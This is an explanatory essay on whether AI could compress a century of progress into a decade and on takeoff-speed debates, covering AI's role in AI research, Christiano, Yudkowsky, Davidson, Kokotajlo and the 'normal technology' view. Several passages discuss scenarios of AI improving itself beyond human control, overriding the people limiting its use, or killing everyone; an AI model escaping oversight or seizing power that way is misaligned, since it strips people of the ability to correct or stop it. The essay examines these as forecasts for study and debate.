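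This reply helps with the arithmetic but changes what the forecast means. A century of progress made up mainly of mathematics and software would include little like penicillin, jet aircraft or the Moon landing. The reply also holds only if progress in one field can make up for a lack of it in another, which Jones disputes.

Their answer about better experiments is more persuasive. If experiments are the scarce resource, it is worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing the most informative ones and analysing the results. AI could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. People could run more experiments in parallel, with robots taking over later. An AI researcher could also be expert in many fields at once, or spend the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes on one problem.

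MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, did in one year what would have taken laboratories 80 years at the current rate. It sped up one step of biology far more than tenfold. But a protein's shape is only an early clue to whether a drug will work, and developers still have to test the drug on people, so medicine as a whole has not sped up nearly as much.

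To allow for all these obstacles, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise their requirement from 1,000-fold growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, which they offer as a cautious assumption rather than an estimate. But some obstacles don't depend on effort. If doctors need five years to see whether a treatment prevents a disease, ten times as many researchers will not get the answer in six months. Amodei seems to recognise such a limit. *From Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one.

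### What AI has done for AI research so far

AI research should be one of the easiest fields for AI to accelerate because most of the work happens on computers, but it still depends on experiments that need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power on experiments and 10% on the final training of models. A company with unlimited AI researchers would still have to ration computing power for their experiments.

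AI companies have published several measures of how far they have automated this work. Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

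Outside surveys find smaller gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. An earlier METR study measured experienced programmers' speed directly and found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed them down. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people's impressions of their own productivity are still weak evidence.

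OpenAI's figures measure use rather than results. In July 2026 the company reported that the share of its research computing power used for running AI to write code had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies don't usually divert that much of a scarce resource to something they think is useless, although the share may have been very small to begin with.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

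In another experiment, Claude agents worked on using a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak model alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on the correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using about 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

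Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models for a next step without telling them what happened later. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred the best November 2025 model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because the researcher had chosen poorly in every case, this doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between the two models, within five months, is more informative.

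These gains have not yet produced a comparable jump in overall progress. Anthropic's staff report fourfold gains, but the company has found no sustained twofold acceleration. Both can be true because staff contribute only part of the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff contribute a third of research effort and nothing else changes, quadrupling their output multiplies the total by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

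### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Better AI could speed up the research that produces the next AI, which could speed it up again. This kind of feedback does not always lead to lasting acceleration. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a 1959 photocopier. It saved researchers time, including the ones designing photocopiers, but the next machine did not save them enough extra time to keep the process going. They thought there was a roughly even chance that AI would keep it going.

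Cunningham and colleagues set out a condition for what they call *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve for each 1% increase in research effort
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes for each 1% improvement in algorithms

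Each round of improvement leads to a larger round if the product is above one, but the gains shrink and the acceleration dies out if it is below one.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Algorithms had been improving about threefold a year while research inputs grew at about the same rate, so they set the return to research at one, meaning that 1% more input improves algorithms by 1%. From past models, they estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index. A one-point gain therefore requires algorithms to improve by about 15%, so acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least that much.

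The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over that period, their productivity rose about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough, and plausible changes to its assumptions can move the result in either direction. If the fourfold gain applies only to staff, and staff are a third of research effort, the figure falls from 9% to about 3% per point. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one of the estimates they list has it, and their other values stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and they expect the current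 figure to be higher and rising.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI progress as sped up by feedback, as AI helps improve AI, and slowed by the growing difficulty of research. In that model, rapid progress doesn't prove that AI progress is feeding on itself, since it can also happen for other reasons, such as companies spending more. The feedback can also pass the threshold at which progress feeds on itself before anyone notices an acceleration.

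The speed of AI progress also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that AI capability could approach infinity within a finite time only if the time needed for each round rapidly approached zero. This seems hard to achieve, since training a large model takes months. Ord also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity in a finite time. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will grow as companies add more computing power and AI agents, because the agents will increasingly repeat one another's work. It predicts large social changes from AI within a few years, but with progress closer to linear than exponential.

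In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of the effective computing power behind AI would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Two members of Cunningham's group, writing for METR (2026), say that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

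MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario still gets a century of progress in a decade without such an acceleration. That pace depends more on whether AI becomes good enough to replace human researchers across science, but almost all the evidence from 2026 concerns research on AI. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid gains are most likely in work that a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics. AI might then become extremely good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at designing a clinical trial or getting a new material to work in a factory.

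## Whether such a period would be a slow takeoff

A century of progress in ten years could be a slow takeoff by one widely used definition. Forecasters measure takeoff speed in at least three ways, and the same ten years can be slow on one measure and fast on another.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

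Christiano's test, from his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), uses economic growth instead. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, mainly measures what AI can do. Its takeoff begins when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could take over all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. Working out where a pipe is leaking is a cognitive task for a plumber, but tightening the pipe is not. Davidson weights tasks by pay, so proofreading counts for 3% if 3% of all earnings pay for time spent on it. "Readily" means that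 automating the task would be profitable and that employers could make the necessary changes within a year. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task.

Davidson calls this a *capabilities takeoff*, and calls the growth in AI's effects on the world an *impact takeoff*. The distinction resembles the one between frontier performance and diffusion.

### Why a slow takeoff is not gentle

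Christiano calls a takeoff "slow" when weaker AI systems transform the world first, so that the strongest arrive in a world already changing very quickly. He contrasts this with a fast takeoff, in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

In 2017 Christiano's best guess was that each doubling of world output would take about half as long as the one before. If an eight-year doubling is followed by doublings of four years, two years and one year, output grows 16-fold in 15 years. The whole twentieth century managed about 19-fold. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay that criticises part of Christiano's argument, notes that even his version of takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view. (The "gentle singularity" that Sam Altman of OpenAI predicts is a claim about how change feels.)

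Christiano also wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact "sooner". Suppose the most powerful AI arrives in 2040 whether takeoff is fast or slow. In a fast takeoff, the economy of 2038 looks much like today's, while in a slow one AI may already have doubled the size of the economy by then.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, replied in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He called the word "sooner" disingenuous because using it assumes the most powerful AI would arrive on the same date whether takeoff was slow or fast. He thinks people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect everything to happen later, including AI's first large effects.

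Davidson's model gives Christiano some support. If human-level AI is equally hard to build in a slow takeoff and a fast one, it arrives earlier in the slow one, because weaker systems start speeding up research sooner. In one set of runs, making the takeoff two years shorter delayed its end by three years. Yudkowsky would probably reject the assumption of equal difficulty, since he thinks the difficulty depends on whether he or Christiano is right about how AI improves.

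Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that people who expect a slow takeoff should worry less about getting every technical detail right in advance and work more on their ability to steer governments and companies, since there will be time to use it.

### The definitions applied to the century

A change that takes a hundred years is slow by Bostrom's durations, and the same change in ten years falls at the boundary between moderate and slow.

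For Christiano's test, the useful figures are the times world output took to double. Davidson calculated them from a data set compiled by David Roodman:

| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Years at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 31 | 3.1 |
| 1962 | 26 | 2.6 |
| 1977 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 2000 | 23 | 2.3 |
| 2019 | 19 | 1.9 |

The estimates are rough. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* (2017) uses figures from DeLong, in which output doubles over the 40 years to 1940, then over the next 20, 15 and 20 years. On either set of figures, output never doubled in anything close to four years, so Christiano's test, which compares two kinds of very fast doubling, does not apply to the actual century.

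At ten times the twentieth century's speed, every doubling of output takes between one and four years. Such a decade would pass the test for a slow takeoff, provided that no one-year doubling began too early. Suppose growth jumped from 3% a year to 34%, the rate that fits the century's growth into ten years. After about 26 months, output would be twice what it had been four years earlier. If output began doubling every year only after that point, the takeoff would be slow, but if it began doing so after 18 months, the takeoff would be fast, even though growth in those months had been far beyond anything in the twentieth century.

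This assumes that output grows as much as it did in the twentieth century. A century of technological progress could add much less:

| What repeats a century's growth in ten years | Growth a year | Output after four years |
|---|---|---|
| All world output | 34% | 3.3 times |
| Output per person only | 17% | 1.9 times |
| Total factor productivity only | 13% | 1.6 times |
| Inventions that businesses have not yet adopted | 3% | 1.1 times |

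Only the top row contains a four-year doubling, though output per person comes close. The productivity figure would be higher if it included the extra machinery that a richer economy could afford. MacAskill and Moorhouse define their century by total factor productivity and accept that much of the progress might come in fields such as mathematics. Their decade could therefore happen in full without the four-year doubling that Christiano's test requires.

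Davidson also turns Christiano's idea into a ratio by dividing each doubling time by the next. He calls a ratio of four or more fast and a ratio of two or less slow. Every ratio in the twentieth century after 1913 was below two. If output went straight from doubling in 19 years to doubling in 2.3 years, the ratio would be about eight. The same decade would then be slow by the four-year test but fast by the ratio, because the four-year test doesn't measure how abruptly growth reached 19% a year.

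Another of Davidson's measures is the time it takes for annual growth to rise from 5% to 20%. He thinks 5% would be a sign that something extraordinary was happening, and that people would struggle to keep up at 20%. World growth last averaged more than 5% over five years in 1974, but it never approached 20%. He also excludes growth from recovery after a war, which would rule out at least part of the post-war boom.

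His main measure fits the comparison less well. In 2000, no AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, so by that measure the takeoff had not begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse start their decade once AI can match human researchers, and by then it could probably do most other cognitive tasks too. Most of a capabilities takeoff would then be over before that decade's century of progress started.

### Historical precedents

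World output has grown much faster in some eras than in others, so a fast takeoff might have happened before, driven by farming or industry instead of AI. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020; corresponding author Daniel Kokotajlo) looked for cases in historical estimates of world output listed on Wikipedia, most of them from DeLong. For each doubling, it checked whether output had already doubled over a period at most four times as long.

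Two doublings appear to be exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, although it had probably never before doubled in as few as 24,000 years. The second case relies on extrapolating the growth rate of the preceding 15,000 years, at which a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

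A third case came close. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled over the 1,200 years before. However, an earlier doubling had finished by 1200, and some of the growth after 1300 was recovery because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

By this measure, even the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling that ended in 1570 took 600 years and the next three took 200, 100 and 40, so each was at least a third as long as the one before. Christiano has said that he meant his threshold to be faster than historical precedent, with the possible exception of farming.

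Nothing in the past 5,000 years would count as a fast takeoff, which is moderate evidence against one, but the period contains only one transformation on the scale of industrialisation. The two exceptions come from times when nobody kept accounts, and a doubling in 1,000 years is growth of only 0.07% a year, too slow for anyone at the time to notice.

### The argument that weaker AI comes first

Christiano's main argument has two premises. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse one would already transform the world, affecting growth and military power almost as much as the better one would. If both are true, the incredibly intelligent AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

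He supports this with an economic argument. If a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier. That would have been enough to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and to earn enormous profits from it for six months. In an industry where many companies look for such opportunities, we should expect one of them to take this one.

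Human evolution is an obvious counterexample. Chimpanzee brains are built much like human ones, but chimpanzees have not built even a tenth of a civilisation. Christiano replied that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that an animal's other abilities can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for them. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects it to improve more smoothly in AI.

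### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come before one that changes the world, but denies that its effect must be only slightly smaller. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago in 1942. An hour before it worked, the reactor was almost finished but produced far less energy.

A small change in how fast neutrons multiply can determine whether a chain reaction dies out or grows. Suppose each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last. A thousand neutrons dwindle to about 370 after a thousand generations, and practically none are left after ten thousand. If the factor is 1.001, they grow to about 2,700 after a thousand generations and 22 million after ten thousand. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI could cross a similar threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration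 has the same form.

He also points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that none of the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes flew at a lower speed. He rejects Christiano's explanation of the chimpanzees too. He argues that evolution needed only a fairly small change to an ape's brain to produce human brains, which are general enough to design a nuclear plant. A design that generalises this widely is therefore possible, whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI developers might come across it suddenly.

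Yudkowsky's best argument about output is that regulation and habit can keep better AI from raising it much. He points out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait is mostly for trials and approval, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add almost nothing to output. Perfect machine translation would not remove the laws that restrict trade and migration. He also imagines a company with the technology to produce a true self-driving car, but the world ends a few years before the car would have gone on sale.

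He therefore expects world output to stay on its usual path, growing at perhaps 5% a year, until an AI powerful enough to ignore the rules kills everyone within seconds. If the AI's own expansion across the solar system counts as a one-year doubling of output, he is willing to predict that no four-year doubling will come before it.

The nuclear example only partly supports Yudkowsky. The Chicago reactor crossed its threshold suddenly but at first produced about half a watt. Nuclear weapons followed in less than three years, while nuclear power stations took more than a decade. Crossing the threshold therefore changed military power long before it visibly affected economic output, which fits Yudkowsky's view that output may not reflect the most important effects. But a usable weapon did not come immediately, because people had to build large plants first.

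### Christiano's answers

In the same exchange, Christiano argued that the speed of takeoff depends on how fast AI is improving when it catches up with people. AI's contribution to AI research starts small and grows. If human researchers take about a year to make AI twice as useful, AI's contribution should overtake theirs when AI could also double its usefulness in about a year, because an AI that could do this in ten seconds would have overtaken them long before. Once AI has overtaken human researchers, he suggested, the next doubling of research speed might take six months and the one after that three. Progress would become extremely fast, but it would begin at a pace people can observe.

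He made a similar point about the system that Yudkowsky fears. If an AI could improve itself beyond human control in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have done it first.

Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, as an example of a sudden jump. Christiano replied that such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had set the records, and that even this one amounted to only a few years of progress. He expected companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI research before a takeoff, leaving few easy improvements to find. Yudkowsky answered that the decisive project might be an odd prototype at the edge of the industry, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was at a time when far more money went into other transport.

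On regulation, Christiano listed things that AI could help people build, including factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment. Some governments would refuse to allow this, but he thought it improbable that all of them would. This seems right for a takeoff that lasts many years. It is less convincing for a short one, since a single willing country would still need time to build the factories.

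He also named conditions under which he would be wrong. If people refused to let AI speed up AI research and then changed their minds one day, he thought a fast takeoff would be very likely. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet. Yudkowsky would not commit to many predictions about what would happen before the end of the world, and Christiano objected that people shouldn't claim credit for predictions they hadn't made. They came closest to a bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year. Christiano thought this very likely to happen before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that if AI caused the growth, and it wasn't just a recovery from the pandemic, it would sound much more like Christiano's view coming true.

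### How gradual progress could still be sudden

Davidson's model shows that a takeoff can be short even if AI never makes a sudden jump. The model tracks *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. The length of the takeoff is then the time it takes to cross that gap:

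years = log(gap) / log(growth factor per year)

If effective compute grows fivefold a year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes 5.7 years. If it grows 100-fold a year, crossing it takes two years. Davidson thought both rates were possible once AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks. Such AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Companies were spending roughly $120 billion a year on research into AI software and chips, so they would have good reason to spend much more. AI would also be doing part of the research. His central estimate for the takeoff was about three years, with a 15% chance of less than one year and a 40% chance of more than five.

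Any estimate of the gap's size is close to a guess. Davidson allowed for anything from tenfold to a billionfold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that range alone means a takeoff could last anywhere from one to nine years.

Output could respond more slowly, because people still need machines and materials. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited thinking raises output only about fourfold until technology improves or people build more physical capital. He expected businesses to take about ten years to go from actually using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%, if AI does what people want. If it doesn't, he thought its impact could come suddenly, when it overrides the people who had been limiting its use.

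Output can also jump when AI's contribution grows at a perfectly steady rate, because AI starts as such a small part of the total. Suppose the rest of the economy produces 100 units every year, and AI can replace human work completely. The table compares AI output that triples each year with AI output that grows tenfold:

| Year | AI output if it triples | World output | AI output if it grows tenfold | World output |
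|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 104 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 3 | 11 | 111 | 1 | 101 |
| 4 | 33 | 133 | 10 | 110 |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

If AI output triples each year, world output almost doubles between year 1 and year 5, and a little ordinary growth elsewhere would complete the doubling. The first one-year doubling begins at year 5, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output grows tenfold each year, a one-year doubling begins about five weeks after year 4, when world output is only about 12% above its starting level. The takeoff is then fast, even though AI's own growth rate stays constant throughout.

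The dividing line between a slow and a fast takeoff is a growth factor of about three, or 3.2 if the rest of the economy grows at 3% a year. Christiano has made this calculation. He expects AI and people to need each other's work for some time, which would spread the change over more years. But he later raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, mostly because of cases close to the dividing line.

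### Kokotajlo's case against measuring output

Kokotajlo cares about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe. He thinks output is the wrong thing to watch because this point could easily come before output speeds up.

One of his reasons is that AI must do millions of jobs more cheaply than people to transform the economy, but a single system that cost $1 million a day to run might be enough to guide a political faction to power. Another is that companies would need time to design products, build factories and displace established rivals, while a conquest can be quick. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. Governments might also keep their best AI for themselves, so that it never reached the market.

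Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonisation. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and he thinks it was already fairly clear who would dominate the world. World output did not speed up noticeably until later, so anyone watching only output would have missed this.

Christiano disputed this. Britain's population, a rough guide to its output at the time, grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. He thought European growth was already extraordinary by earlier standards. Kokotajlo replied that he now thought the example supported his case less, and agreed that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output. He still thought most of his argument applied to it.

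Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by the conditions that matter for safety, including smaller failures that people can learn from, widespread concern about the risks, and several competing AI projects rather than one. He admits that this definition is vaguer than Christiano's, but it would reveal a dangerous period that did not show up in the growth figures. Davidson partly agrees. He reports output measures but relies mainly on capabilities, because economic signs may appear only long after AI becomes dangerous.

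### Output and capabilities to late 2026

World output has kept growing at roughly 3% a year, apart from a fall in 2020 and a recovery in 2021 that took growth above 5%. It has not grown 10% in any year or come close to doubling in four years. American productivity has grown faster since late 2019, but AI is unlikely to have caused all of the improvement, which began before most firms used AI. Even if AI had caused all of it, the effect would be tiny compared with what Christiano's test requires.

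Capabilities have changed much more, especially in software. When Christiano and Yudkowsky talked in September 2021, OpenAI's coding model Codex was new, and Christiano thought it was not yet useful. He predicted that coding assistants would gradually improve and speed up programming significantly before any takeoff. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code.

This is a modest success for Christiano, but it does not refute Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky had said that "super Codex" within ten years would not surprise him much, and his confident predictions were about what happens after AI becomes far more general. Christiano also expected competitors to erode the large profit margins of the chip designer Nvidia, and its shares to fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI, but Nvidia became the world's most valuable company. That counts a little against his assumption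 that competition quickly removes a leader's advantage.

Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo would expect rapid progress in AI while output stays on trend, but this also fits the early stages of a slow takeoff. It is also unclear how far AI has come on Davidson's scale. In 2023 he doubted that AI could readily automate even 1% of cognitive tasks. Tests of software skills cannot show whether the figure has now reached 20%, and surveys of businesses mostly measure how much they use AI.

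Davidson's figures suggest that if AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, businesses could gain trillions of dollars a year from it after about a year of reorganisation. A few more years without such a gain would be evidence that AI had not reached 20%, or that regulation and habit hold back its use as much as Yudkowsky thinks.

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff also cannot be met right away. If world growth jumped to 50% a year in October 2026, output would not be double its level of four years earlier until about spring 2028. Anyone who expects a one-year doubling to begin before then is predicting a fast takeoff by his test, even if AI improves gradually in the meantime.

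## The argument from the same history that AI will take decades

World output can double in four years only if AI spreads through a large part of the economy in about that time. Some people who have studied earlier technologies expect the spread to take decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. One of their main examples is David's history of the electric factory, in which the large gains came about forty years after Edison's first power stations.

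They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean small. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines have taken over most physical ones, but they reject the idea that it will transform the world suddenly or escape human control. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that "normal" doesn't mean predictable, since cars and social media both changed society in ways that were hard to foresee from the technology alone. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that "normal" is the wrong word for a future in which AI can stand in for people in much of what they do. This seems a fair objection to the title, but it doesn't address the argument.

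### A speed limit at every stage

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to a changed economy into four stages. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gave an example of each from computer programming:

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Neglect of unfashionable ideas; the cost of computing power |
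| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | A code editor with AI | Failures that appear only in real use |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Individuals making simple apps | The time it takes to learn and to change habits |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and customs change | Extreme personalisation | Regulation; the need for many people to agree |

Their conclusion depends least on invention. They suspect that AI researchers concentrate on popular ideas, as happened during the decades when most researchers ignored neural networks. But they think the economic effects would be slow even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

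Comparing a chess program with a self-driving car shows the limit on innovation. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. It could lose millions of games without harming anyone. A self-driving car has to learn on real roads, and its developers can't put many more cars there until they trust the current version. Development has taken more than two decades. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra distinguishes two causes of delay. Developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want the system tested on them while it still makes mistakes.

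Tests on old data can miss serious faults. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, developed a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This made it look accurate on past records, but a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for sepsis already suspects it. In hospitals, the tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

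Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes can do serious harm. They listed about 50 ways organisations use software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Even where safety matters less, a firm's most useful knowledge may exist only in its employees' heads, so each firm may have to work out for itself how to use AI.

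They also have an economic reason to expect gradual change. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap and people move to work that machines can't yet do. They expect much of this new work to be telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

### Two centuries from the steam engine to the tractor

Jason Crawford, the founder of Roots of Progress, bases a similar forecast on the history of steam. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. An astute observer might have correctly predicted that engines would one day drive factories, ships and carriages and make horses obsolete. But factories took more than fifty years to use engines widely, steamships and locomotives took about a century to appear, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later.

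Much of the delay came from the engine's faults. Newcomen's engine only moved up and down, so the best way to run a factory with it was to pump water back up to a water wheel. It also wasted so much fuel that it was practical mainly at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. James Watt's engine wasted much less, because he cooled the steam in a separate vessel and kept the main cylinder hot. But it was too heavy for a locomotive, which needed high-pressure steam. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, where heavy machines damage the soil. Tractors became common only after engineers developed the internal combustion engine.

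Crawford notices that these transitions have been getting faster. Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so he guesses that AI will take decades. He still expects the final effect to be large, and thinks sustained growth above 10% a year is "not-crazy".

Crawford's history mostly shows how long engineers needed to make a good engine, while Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with the delays that remain once a technology works. Someone who expects AI to speed up research could accept Crawford's account of Watt and still think that AI's faults will be fixed much sooner than the engine's were. The starting date is also unclear. Researchers built neural networks in the 1950s, the design behind today's language models dates from 2017, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Depending on which date is used, a transition that takes "decades" could be well advanced or barely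 under way.

In 2026, the economist Paul Krugman called electrification a good precedent for AI but said he thinks two others deserve equal weight. Productivity grew very quickly after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s ended disappointingly early. If AI follows the same path as the computer, its economic benefits could arrive late and fade quickly.

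### The productivity J-curve

Firms that reorganise around a new technology can look less productive at first, even if the reorganisation is a good investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts AI may have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and put its data in order. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but don't count most of the result as investment, so measured output per hour falls. Later the firm benefits from the reorganisation without having to repeat the work, and measured productivity rises faster than true productivity. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

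Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It moves ten of them to reorganisation for two years, after which everyone returns to production and produces 15% more than before:

| Year | Workers producing | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Output if the reorganisation counts at cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
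| 4 | 100 | 0 | 115 | 115 |

The official figures show a 10% fall in year 2 and a 28% rise in year 4. If the statistics included the reorganisation, they would show no fall and a rise of 15%.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated the size of this hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a firm's computers and software at much more than they cost, the difference may reflect the training and reorganisation that went with them. By this method, American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures implied. Share prices also reflect investors' optimism about the future, so the estimate could be too high.

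The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, since they could mean either that firms are making valuable changes or that the technology isn't much use. It also doesn't predict how long the dip lasts. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the United States was starting to emerge from the dip, based on strong growth in output per hour in 2025. Total factor productivity grew slowly that year, which gives his argument less support.

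### Why AI might spread faster

A software company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature in a day, whereas crews had to run a power line to each farm. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion", because people with access to a product may hardly use it. They criticise a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Instagram was of little use until a person's friends joined, Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription. Two months is also too short for anyone to reorganise their work.

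Their other evidence is weaker. They note that ChatGPT took roughly another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, which suggests growth slowed once curious early users had tried it. But OpenAI reported 700 million weekly users in August 2025, the month before they published the guide.

They also point out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. Altman's figures at the time were under 1% for free users and 7% for those on the standard paid plan. GPT-5 could choose a thinking model automatically, so users no longer had to change their habits, and within days of its release these shares rose to 7% and 24%.

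Scott Alexander makes a more general objection in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive ones will determine the pace of change. A hospital needs meetings, a contract worth millions and staff training before anyone can use a sepsis tool, but doctors can ask ChatGPT about a patient without any of these.

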